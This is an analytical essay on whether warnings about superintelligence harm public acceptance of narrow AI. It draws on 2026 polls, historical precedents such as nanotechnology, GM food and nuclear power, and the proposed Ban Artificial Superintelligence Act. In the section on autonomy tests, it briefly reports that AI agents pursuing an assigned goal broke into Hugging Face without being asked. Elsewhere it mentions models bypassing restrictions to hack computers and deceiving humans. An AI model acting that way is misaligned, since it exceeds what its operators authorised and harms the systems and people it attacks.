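Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, is the clearest case in which dislike of AI had consequences. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, and noise was another main reason (Texas Scorecard, 2026). *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opposition to local construction had jumped between December and September, and that most people wanted building slowed or halted.

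These are the objections people would raise to any large factory that used a lot of water. Some opponents may mention electricity bills because that sounds more reasonable at a public meeting than saying AI could end the world. Poll respondents also can't choose dangerous AI as a reason if the pollster doesn't list it. But people who live beside a noisy building have reason enough to oppose it without a hidden fear of AI.

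These people do not necessarily support Amodei's slowdown. Many would presumably accept the same data centre if it were in another state and paid for its own power. The risk to narrow AI is indirect. If fewer data centres make computing more expensive, a hospital could pay more for its scan software even though nobody there fears AI.

### Schools

New York City and Los Angeles announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, the month of the loudest warnings, but public worry about AI in schools is older. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, nearly two-thirds of Americans said AI would make education worse, and only 27% said it would improve it. In an earlier study that The Decoder cites, teachers reported a decline in their students' thinking two and a half to three times as often as the average respondent. These complaints are about chatbots that write homework, and they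 don't depend on whether superintelligence is possible.

The October Ipsos poll is consistent with this. It found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. A parent with that fear has a reason to support a ban even if they don't worry about machines escaping control.

How a ban affects narrow AI depends on its wording. A ban on "AI" might cover a program that marks arithmetic or one that warns of a storm during a school trip, but a ban on "generative AI" would not.

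### How use and dislike can rise together

AI use grew while public opinion of it worsened. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024. The real increase may be larger, because the 2024 figure includes anyone who had ever used one. About a quarter of adults used them daily. Boudreau reports that a majority used AI at least once a day by September, but that figure is for AI in general, which can include much more than chatbots.

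People who defend the warnings often cite the large increase in AI users as evidence that alarm doesn't put people off.

Users and critics may be different people, which would help explain how the number of users can grow while those who stay away become more hostile. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

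But many people both worry about AI and find it useful. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally, so at least 7% said both. These views are compatible, just as a commuter can hate what cars have done to her city and still drive to work. If her employer requires the car, she may resent it more each year. According to SmarterArticles, an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News found that 53% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

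In another YouGov poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In December 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% among everybody. These results fit poorly with the idea that fear of strong AI drives people away from today's products. Perhaps heavy users are impressed by what the models can do, which makes both the usefulness and the danger easier to believe in.

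### Why rising use doesn't exclude lost acceptance

Still, the figures on use don't rule out the possibility that the warnings reduced it. Chatbots improved between 2024 and 2026, and companies built them into software people already had, so use would probably have grown whatever anyone said about extinction. Suppose that without the warnings 55% of adults would have been using chatbots by February 2026. Then the warnings would have lowered use by six percentage points, or roughly 16 million people, even though it rose from 33% to 49%.

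Ride counts for driverless taxis have the same problem, and a worse one. The number of rides depends on how many cars a company runs and in how many cities, so it can double in a year when more residents decide never to get in. Ride counts include only people who accepted the service, so learning about the others requires repeated surveys asking residents of cities that have it whether they would use it.

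Chatbots are also the wrong product for judging whether alarm about strong AI harms the reception of narrow AI, because they are not narrow AI. Usage figures do not count patients who refuse to have software analyze their scans, and patients may not be asked.

The closest thing to a trend for particular tasks comes from Gallup, which asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does them better than people, worse, or about as well. The share of Americans who answered "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, with most of the change going to "about as well". The share hardly moved for hiring. Americans thus came to think somewhat better of AI at most of these tasks over three years of warnings, even as general opinion of AI worsened in several polls.

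This is the best evidence from events against a large spillover, but it concerns opinions of AI's skill, which can differ from acceptance of its use. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if the AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose the human alone and 81% wanted both. A better opinion of the tool's ability would not have changed those answers much, because people were already answering on the premise that it was more accurate.

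Nobody seems to have asked the public that question before 2026, so we can't tell whether the share of people who want no AI at all, now 14%, is growing. Annenberg's panel would be a good place to start, by asking about one narrow use of AI before and after the next prominent warning.

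## What genetically modified food, nuclear power and nanotechnology show

We can't know how the public would have received narrow AI without the warnings about strong AI since 2023, so people who fear spillover often cite older technologies whose fate we already know. Researchers told the House of Lords committee, for example, that AI might meet the same hostility as genetically modified crops. But *Narratives for Nanotech*, an essay about such comparisons, points out that people choose different ones depending on which features of the new technology they think essential. A developer who fears a backlash will probably think of modified maize, while a critic who fears hidden harm will think of asbestos.

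Three questions help to judge whether a precedent supports the claim:

- Was there alarm about an extreme or frightening version of the technology?
- Did acceptance of the modest, useful version fall afterwards?
- Did the alarm cause the fall, or did people have another reason to turn against the useful version?

A case shows spillover only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The public may have rejected a product after a scare because the product was bad or did nothing for its intended buyers.

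### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules, and most of it is mundane, such as the tiny ceramic particles in some sunscreens. But K. Eric Drexler, who did much to popularise the word, imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he warned that such machines might threaten the planet if they escaped control, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

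The alarm grew from April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". In November 2002 Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey*, a thriller in which a swarm of tiny robots attacks people. *Let Us Prey*, by the historian McCray (2013), recounts that the novel became a number one bestseller and that Crichton also wrote about nanotechnology for a newspaper supplement with millions of readers. Early in 2003 a Canadian group that had campaigned against modified food published a report attacking nanotechnology. Prince Charles and the astronomer Martin Rees also gave warnings.

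The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) records the worries that nanotechnologists brought to Congress on 9 April 2003. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, said that fear could "bring the growing nanotechnology industry to its knees" even if the dangers never became real, though her written statement cites no poll to support this. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, said that fear and hope about the long-term technology were "spilling over onto the near-term nanotechnology". Her claim is almost word for word the one now made about AI. Both women also had requests for Congress. Colvin asked for up to 5% of the research budget to go to studies of side effects, and Peterson asked for a review of whether Drexler's machines were feasible.

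A year later the political scientist Michael Cobb and his colleague Jane Macoubrie reported a telephone survey of 1,536 Americans. Flagg's (2005) review of 20 studies for science museums, *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reports that 8% of respondents had read or talked about *Prey*, and that they did not differ significantly from the rest in how they weighed nanotechnology's risks and benefits. McCray cites the same article as showing that *Prey* made people more positive. The novel did not put people off in either account. But 8% of the sample is only about 120 people, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect. People who pick up a thriller about technology may also have already liked technology.

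The survey's question about dangers is more informative because everyone answered it. Asked which of five risks was the most important to avoid, 32% chose loss of privacy, 24% an arms race, 19% particles building up in the body and 14% economic disruption. Self-replicating robots came last with 12%, according to the Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004).

Flagg's review also allows a comparison of opinion before and after *Prey*:

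| Year | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3,909 online volunteers | Do this century's technologies threaten to make humans an endangered species? | Fewer than 10% agreed |
| 2001 | European Union residents | Nanotechnology's effect on our way of life over 20 years | 29% positive, 53% don't know |
| 2004 | 1,536 Americans | Nanotechnology's benefits against its risks | About 40% saw more benefit, about 40% an even balance |
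| 2005 | European Union residents | Much the same as in 2001 | About 50% positive, 40% don't know |

Among Europeans who gave an opinion, the share who were positive about nanotechnology rose from about 62% in 2001 to more than 80% in 2005, although *Prey* and most of the public warnings appeared in those years. Terre Satterfield and colleagues later combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan, and *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009) reports that people who saw more benefit than risk outnumbered those who saw more risk by three to one. So acceptance of the modest version of nanotechnology did not fall, though we can't know whether it would have risen faster without the talk of grey goo.

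The nanotechnology case is limited because few people were paying attention. In the British poll that the Royal Society helped to publish in March 2004, 29% had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could define it, according to Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004). In Satterfield's surveys, 44% had no view on whether the benefits outweighed the risks. *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) attributes the low perception of risk to a lack of vivid, frightening images, which suggests that Crichton's swarm had not stuck in most people's minds. By contrast, most Americans followed the news about AI in September 2026. The nanotechnology case therefore shows that a bestseller and some famous names can fail to harm a technology most people have never heard of, but it is much weaker evidence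 about a technology that people use every day.

Experiments from the period also found small effects. Cobb gave some people in the 2004 survey extra information about risks or benefits, and Flagg reports that this changed attitudes by 10 points at most. Trust was more fragile, as about half of the sample had little trust in business leaders to protect people from the risks, and three quarters of those who heard about dangers other than health risks felt the same. If a scare had harmed nanotechnology, it would more likely have done so through distrust of the companies than through fear of robots.

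### Researchers who feared the public's fear

In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Twente, argued that nanotechnologists relied on "folk theories", beliefs that people act on although nobody has properly checked them.

One such belief was that the public first welcomes a technology and then turns against it, as it supposedly did with modified crops. Colvin had called this the "wow-to-yuck" path. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a summary of the article, gives Rip's reply that critics had attacked genetic engineering from the beginning and that public unease went back to the 1970s. Rip also thought that researchers attributed to the public a fear that surveys did not find, and he called this "nanophobia-phobia". His best example, according to Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, was the widespread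 worry that a film of *Prey* would cause a backlash. McCray remembers people discussing the film over coffee at meetings in 2005 and 2006, but it had still not appeared when he wrote in 2013.

In studies from 1982, Rip had already found that the public was less positive about chemistry than chemists were, but less negative than chemists expected. AI researchers may also be overestimating public hostility, although polls do find a good deal of it.

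The alarm did affect officials. The briefing paper for the 2003 hearing cited both Joy and *Prey*, and the bill under discussion would have set up research into the social and ethical side of nanotechnology. In late 2004 the National Science Foundation announced plans for a centre on nanotechnology in society, and it funded two a year later. McCray, who helped write the proposal for one of them, thinks *Prey* contributed at least indirectly. Frightening stories may thus lead legislators to fund research on a technology's side effects while they continue to fund the technology itself.

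The parallel with AI also fails because the warnings come from different sources. Colvin told the committee that most academic nanotechnologists saw substantial problems with the idea of self-replicating machines. Warnings about strong AI come partly from the people who build the most capable models, so the public has more reason to take those warnings seriously.

### Modified food and modified medicine

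Colvin also told the committee that everyone in biotechnology knew how "problems in one area can taint the entire discipline". The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, had already found the opposite, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000). By late 1999, Europeans had become increasingly opposed to genetically modified food, but they still supported medical uses of biotechnology and the cloning of human cells and tissues, though not of animals.

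The gap was still there six years later. In a 2005 survey of 25,000 people, respondents widely saw modified food as useless, morally unacceptable and risky, according to The Scientist's *More Europeans back biotech*. Yet 59% supported research on embryonic stem cells, and approval of medical and industrial biotechnology had risen sharply since 2002. Times Higher Education's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* adds that more than 70% backed incentives for fuels and plastics made with biotechnology. GMWatch, which campaigns against modified food, reports in *More Europeans opposed to GM food* (2010) that support for it fell from 1996 to 2010 and that strong support was down to 5%.

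Opponents of modified food called it "Frankenfood", and it lost its market in much of Europe. But the alarm was about the food itself, so its rejection is not spillover. Spillover would have meant that people also turned against medicines because of the food, and the surveys found no sign of this. Support for medical biotechnology surged while most Europeans were rejecting modified food, so it is hard to believe that alarm about the food greatly reduced that support, though it might have been even higher without the dispute.

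What separated the two uses matters for AI, because it may tell us which kinds of narrow AI are at risk.

Visible benefit is the explanation with the best evidence. BioWorld reports that Europeans thought gene therapy was risky but were prepared to discount the risk because the therapy was useful. The survey report concluded that people would stay sceptical of modified food until they saw a benefit for consumers. Benefit can't be the whole explanation, because some people rejected every reason they were offered for buying modified food. The others tended to accept several reasons at once.

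"Gene therapy" and "genetically modified food" both plainly refer to genes, but the public treated them very differently, so the shared reference seems to have mattered little. Morality alone doesn't explain the gap either, since a majority supported research on embryos.

Choice and trust are plausible explanations but harder to check. A patient usually discusses a treatment with a doctor before agreeing to it, while a shopper may eat modified maize without knowing it. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who also spoke at the 2003 hearing, blamed the developers of modified food for ignoring the public until it was too late. Colvin blamed them for publishing too little safety data. A survey that compares food with medicine can't separate these explanations, because food and medicine differ in all these ways at once.

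If benefit matters most, software that finds tumours should keep its support, much as gene therapy did. Software that lets an insurer refuse claims more cheaply is more like modified maize, which may help explain why it did so badly in Pew's survey.

Foods and medicines made using genetic modification are separate products, so someone can refuse modified maize and still inject insulin made by modified bacteria without inconsistency. But the same general-purpose AI model can run inside a chatbot that someone fears and a medical assistant that she would welcome, so her distrust of the chatbot is a reason to distrust the assistant.

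### The word "nuclear"

Nuclear technology had the most frightening extreme version, the bomb, and one of its useful versions, nuclear power, did lose public support. Winner told the committee that backing for nuclear power collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, when people began to press questions about cost, safety and waste that had gone unasked for decades. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 then galvanised the opposition. Fear of the bomb probably made these complaints about power stations more persuasive, but a reactor that can melt down is dangerous in its own right, so the collapse could be explained without any spillover from the bomb.

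Medicine and food offer cleaner comparisons, because the same frightening words apply to products with very different uses.

| Technology | Does it use radiation that can damage cells? | What people see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | No | A name without "nuclear" | Routine |
| Nuclear medicine | Yes, inside the patient | The word "nuclear" | Routine, with an image problem |
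| Food irradiation | Yes, on the food, which doesn't become radioactive | A label on the packet | Little used apart from spices |
| Sterilising syringes with gamma rays | Yes, on the equipment | A small symbol on the packet | Routine |

MRI uses a magnet and radio waves to get a signal from the nuclei of atoms in the body, and was originally called nuclear magnetic resonance. *MRIs and the Perception of Risk* (2021) dates the new name to the late 1970s and attributes it to the bad associations of "nuclear". By the mid-1980s, that word had largely dropped out of use for scanning. Use of the scans has grown greatly since, which makes MRI a favourite example of a technology that shed the bad associations of its old name.

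The decision to drop "nuclear" from MRI's name mainly shows that its promoters expected fear of nuclear technology to spill over to the scans, and is weak evidence that it would have. They dropped the word early, so hardly any patients had the chance to refuse a "nuclear" scan, and nobody knows how many would have. Doctors also had a good reason to order the scans whatever their name, because MRI shows soft tissue so well. The nanotechnologists' worries about *Prey* likewise show only that they expected spillover.

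Nuclear medicine is a useful check on whether the word "nuclear" puts people off, because the field kept the name. Doctors give the patient a small amount of a radioactive substance and follow it with a camera, or use a larger dose to treat a disease. Diagnostic Imaging's *Promoters of nuclear industry seek support at SNM for new building* (2003) describes the field's users as stuck with the word. Diagnostic Imaging also reported that recently treated patients could set off the radiation detectors then appearing in American cities, and that one specialist recommended giving them letters to show to security staff. Hospitals still use nuclear medicine every day, so neither the word nor the radioactivity was enough to stop patients from accepting it on a doctor's advice.

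Food irradiation has done far worse. It kills bacteria and insects, and American regulators approved it for poultry in 1990 and for red meat in 1997. Shops must label irradiated food, and few sell much of it. The label may frighten shoppers, but they also have little to gain, since cooking chicken properly kills the same bacteria. Grocers may have avoided it before finding out what shoppers thought. Hospitals buy syringes sterilised with the same kind of radiation, and patients rarely think about it. As with genetic modification, people have accepted irradiation more readily in medicine than in food.

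The promoters of MRI could drop the word "nuclear" without hiding anything that patients feared, because the scan involves no radioactivity. Makers of narrow AI may not be able to drop "AI" as safely. AI software for medical scans often uses the same techniques as the models people are warned about, and some of it may run on a general-purpose model. A company that stopped calling such a product "AI" would be concealing a fact that some patients want to know, and might lose more trust than it saved if they found out.

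Uranium enrichment is the closest nuclear parallel to general-purpose AI models. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so someone who fears bombs can sensibly want limits on it, even if she likes cheap electricity. Similarly, the coding skill that makes a model useful to a hospital's programmers can also help someone break into the hospital's network. Alarm that reduces support for such a model may therefore be a reasonable judgement about the product itself. The older cases in which the useful version kept its support, such as sunscreen, gene therapy and MRI, mostly involved products that people could separate from the thing they feared. Nuclear medicine is a partial exception, because patients accept it even though its most common radioactive tracer comes from uranium split in reactors.

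## Where to draw the line between strong and narrow AI

A law that restricts strong AI but not narrow AI needs a test that an inspector or judge can apply to a particular product. The extremes are easy to tell apart, but general-purpose models are harder to classify, and some obvious tests also misclassify products that are plainly narrow.

### Five tests and four products

Legislators and campaigners have mostly drawn the line using five properties: how many tasks the AI does, how well it does them, how much it does without supervision, how much computing power went into training it, and what its maker intends it for. A good test should count medical scan readers, programs that predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and driverless taxis as narrow AI. People disagree about how to classify a chatbot that also gives medical advice and writes software.

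| Test | Scan reader | Protein-structure predictor | Driverless taxi | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do many tasks? | Spared | Spared | Spared | Restricted |
| Does it act without supervision? | Spared if a doctor checks its marks | Spared | Restricted | Depends on how someone sets it up |
| Does it match or beat people? | Restricted if it beats radiologists | Restricted | Restricted if it drives better than people | Restricted for some tasks |
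| Did training take over 10²⁵ operations? | Spared, unless it runs on a larger model | Spared | Probably spared | Restricted if the model is large |
| Does its maker intend it for general use? | Spared | Spared | Spared | Depends on what the maker declares |

Counting the tasks a system can do separates strong from narrow AI as expected, but there is no agreed definition of a single task. A program that checks medical scans for forty diseases could be counted as doing one task or forty. Breadth is also a poor guide to danger, because a program that designs toxins can be as narrow as one that designs vaccines, and a weak chatbot is broader than either.

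A test based on autonomy would misclassify the taxi as strong AI, because it drives all day with nobody at the wheel. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a bill that avoids this by separating AI as a tool in human hands from AI that might become a "creature" with its own objectives. Under that test the taxi is a tool, since the passenger chooses the destination. But an inspector can't look up a system's objectives. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand of them were looking for answers to an assignment that people had given them. People had set that goal but had not asked for the break-in.

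A ban based only on ability would cover the best narrow tools. The protein program already does something no biologist can do by reading the sequence, and a program that reads scans would become illegal once it found more tumours than radiologists do.

Computing power is the easiest property to check, and developers know it before they release anything. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

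operations = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of training

A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Outside estimates put the training of AlphaFold 2, the best-known protein predictor, at roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/3,000 of that amount. They put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so a limit of 10²⁵ would include a chatbot that hardly anyone would now call strong AI.

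A fixed computing limit also goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, developers could match today's 10²⁵ model after three years with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the limit. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, sets its limit for "advanced" AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and according to CongressDocket it lets Congress approve a different definition proposed by the energy secretary. Small models can also be dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations but set the threshold at 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

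Regulators already judge medical devices by intended use, meaning what the maker sells the device for. This criterion is also the closest to how the public judges AI, one use at a time. It fails for chatbots, because a company can write "not for medical use" in its terms while millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms, and companies will probably change their labels if that lets them avoid a rule.

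### Combining the tests

The tests fail on different products, so combining them helps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed one combination in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would ban AI that is all three of highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and treat systems with only one or two of these properties as tools for which lighter rules are enough. The taxi is autonomous but not general, and the protein program excels at one task but does nothing unless someone runs it.

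This leaves only the chatbot, which is general and increasingly capable. Its autonomy depends on the setup, because the same model can answer a question about a rash or work on software for hours as an agent. A regulator would therefore have to restrict either certain uses of the model or the model itself, based on what it could do.

Other campaigners describe the distinction without proposing a test for it. A statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 first grants that innovative AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then turns to companies that aim to build superintelligence. A draft data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The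 draft names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, among those behind the demand.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has asked members of parliament to sign a statement that recognises the benefits of specialised AI in science and medicine and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) reports that the group has also backed the MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence.

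A newspaper reader can tell that both statements exempt AI that reads scans, but a company cannot tell from either one whether its next chatbot would be allowed. Raus, who opposes such bans, objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition settles when a model has become superintelligent. The lack of a definition matters little to someone deciding whether to sign a statement, but a prosecutor would need one.

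### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to draw a line between strong and narrow AI. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

The sponsors' definition changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the announcement on 3 September 2026, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds"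 humans across "most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The change matters a great deal for the chatbot, because a good general-purpose model of 2026 arguably already matches people across a broad range of tasks, but it is harder to show that it exceeds them in most domains.

Some of the criticism ignores the part about breadth. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) described the ban as covering any AI "equal to or exceeding human capabilities" and suggested that it could cover the software behind ordinary computers and smartphones. A phone's calculator beats people at arithmetic, but not across a broad range of tasks.

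Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the pause's own threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. That would leave most narrow AI unaffected. Casar told a conference that he wanted to pause only the most advanced systems, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that on the day the bill came out, he spoke hopefully of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

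The bill also draws a third boundary, which is the hardest part to reconcile with those assurances. It bans both superintelligence and systems that show any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

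### Whether the bill would ban today's AI

Reason objects that today's leading models already have these traits. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement, in their press release, that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw models already in use.

Other evidence supports this. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

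The sponsors could reply that a model doing a quarter of the work has not automated it. In the September release, Casar described the trait as the capacity for AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". But the bill's "greatly accelerate" is a lower standard than replacing people, and a doubling probably meets it. The sponsors also probably meant to cover today's models, since the release presents those models' abilities as the reason for the bill. Reason has shown that the bill is more than a precaution against a distant machine. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous one thinks current models are.

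Checking the other three products against the bill's traits is more useful for people worried about narrow AI. The scan reader and the taxi seem to escape the ban. The protein predictor may not, because a tool that helps a chemist design a medicine could also help someone design a biological weapon. The bill would then ban the sort of program most likely to produce Casar's medical breakthroughs. Poker software that bluffs would also have one of the traits, because it deceives humans, and software that lays out computer chips might, because it speeds up AI research, perhaps greatly. A court might exempt all these tools by holding that none "could lead to" superintelligence, but their makers would have to wait for the ruling.

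They might not want to wait because, as Reason points out, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. If one worried scientist warns a company that its protein software might help a weapon-maker, and the company sells it anyway, it could have trouble proving that it was merely careless. A large AI laboratory can pay lawyers to argue the point, but a small maker of medical software might drop the product instead.

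On paper, the drafters could fix these problems fairly simply by applying the traits only to systems above a computing threshold, or only to general-purpose models, with a separate rule for biological tools.

The sponsors' later proposal is different. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026).

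A ban of this kind could restrict an activity without restricting possession of a capable model. A hospital could keep using a chatbot capable of AI research, as long as nobody used it to build the next chatbot. All four products would remain legal, which no other rule discussed here achieves as cleanly. But engineers in AI laboratories already use AI for much of their daily work, and a regulator would have difficulty deciding how much help counts as self-improvement. According to Reason, the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

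Some people who take the risks of strong AI seriously did not support the original bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote on the day of the announcement that a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed a permanent, unilateral ban as going too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban.

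### Can people still fear one kind and welcome the other?

Defenders of the distinction can point out that laws often set a threshold on a continuum. Reactor fuel is usually uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, a bomb generally needs around 90%, and international rules treat anything from 20% up as highly enriched. The danger changes little between 19% and 20%, but the threshold works because it is far from most civilian uses and inspectors can measure enrichment.

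Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey and the European polls on modified food and medicine suggest that the public can follow this kind of distinction. Casar tells audiences to think of superintelligence as an "AI superweapon". In an interview published by WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% backed an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. Many of those 70% presumably use chatbots and don't expect to lose them. But the poll can't show whether they would still back the ban if they learned that the bill might cover the model behind their own chatbot.

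The opposing argument is that companies now build general-purpose models with many uses. When the Stanford panel wrote in 2016, a campaigner could condemn superintelligence without mentioning any product on sale. By 2026, one model may serve a hospital's patients, its programmers and a hacker attacking its network, and the people raising the alarm are often talking about the next version of that model. Raus concludes that a ban would stop all improvement of AI models, and he would rather punish conduct such as fraud and hacking, whatever tool the offender used.

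The uranium comparison also weakens here, because no single number measures what a model can do. Two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in ability, and a company can turn a chatbot into an agent without retraining it.

Even the meanings of the terms are shifting. Townhall calls today's general-purpose models "narrow", which would put nearly all AI now on sale on the safe side of the line. By contrast, Trump told the United Nations in September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", and he ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A federal document about storm forecasting may now use almost the same name for its software as the Act uses for the technology it would ban. If spillover occurs through a shared name, this overlap is likely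 to produce it.

Both sides are partly right, but about different products. A scan reader trained only on scans would work just as well if every frontier laboratory closed tomorrow, so a campaigner can oppose superintelligence and defend that software without contradiction. The same is true of most weather models and fraud detectors. A pause would, however, affect the medical adviser inside a general-purpose chatbot. It would leave the current version in place but delay a better one, and the precursor clause, as Reason reads it, could remove the current version as well. Supporters of either measure can argue that its benefits outweigh this loss, but they can't truthfully promise patients that nothing useful will be lost.

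## How to word a warning about strong AI and test it

Few people will read a bill like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Most will see a headline about it, a campaigner's quotation and perhaps a picture, so anyone who wants to warn about strong AI without turning people against narrow AI has to distinguish the two in those few words. There is little evidence on how to do that. Several organisations have tested messages about AI, but mostly to learn which ones make people act or support regulation, and none reports asking whether readers would still let software check their medical scans.

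### Moving people to act and sparing narrow AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* ranks messages by how likely they are to make people act. Its writers, from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, want public pressure for rules on AI, including rules to prevent catastrophe. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method stops people from calling every message important, as they tend to do on rating scales.

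Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three messages about children, which scored similarly to one another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health theme scored much lower because of a single line, in which someone's AI therapist had made them doubt what was real.

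The ranking is only relative, so a message can come last and still have an effect. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the three messages on extinction did. They may also have ranked low because they were poorly worded, even if the theme is a strong one. The writers attribute the result to people's dislike of thinking about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their need for something they can relate to their own lives. They took these ideas from other fields and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI.

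The winning themes may harm the reception of narrow AI. A campaigner who warns a radiographer about her job is criticising narrow AI directly, because the software that may replace her is already on sale. Switching from extinction to jobs might therefore recruit more people but do more harm to the reception of scan software, even if nobody became more afraid of superintelligence. The test didn't measure this, so it is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the ranking as a guide to avoiding spillover.

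### Whom to address

Choosing an audience by politics or education would have helped a campaigner little in October 2025. That month, Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking about 16 AI worries, from deepfakes to superintelligence (*Study Report*). Age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and self-rated knowledge of AI together explained only 8% of the differences in overall worry. Politics probably matters more now, because fear of extinction has since grown among liberals but not among conservatives.

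The 16 worries were also positively correlated, at 0.48 on average. People who are more afraid of superintelligence therefore tend to be more afraid of scams and biased software, so an audience that responds well to a warning about strong AI may already be uneasy about narrow AI.

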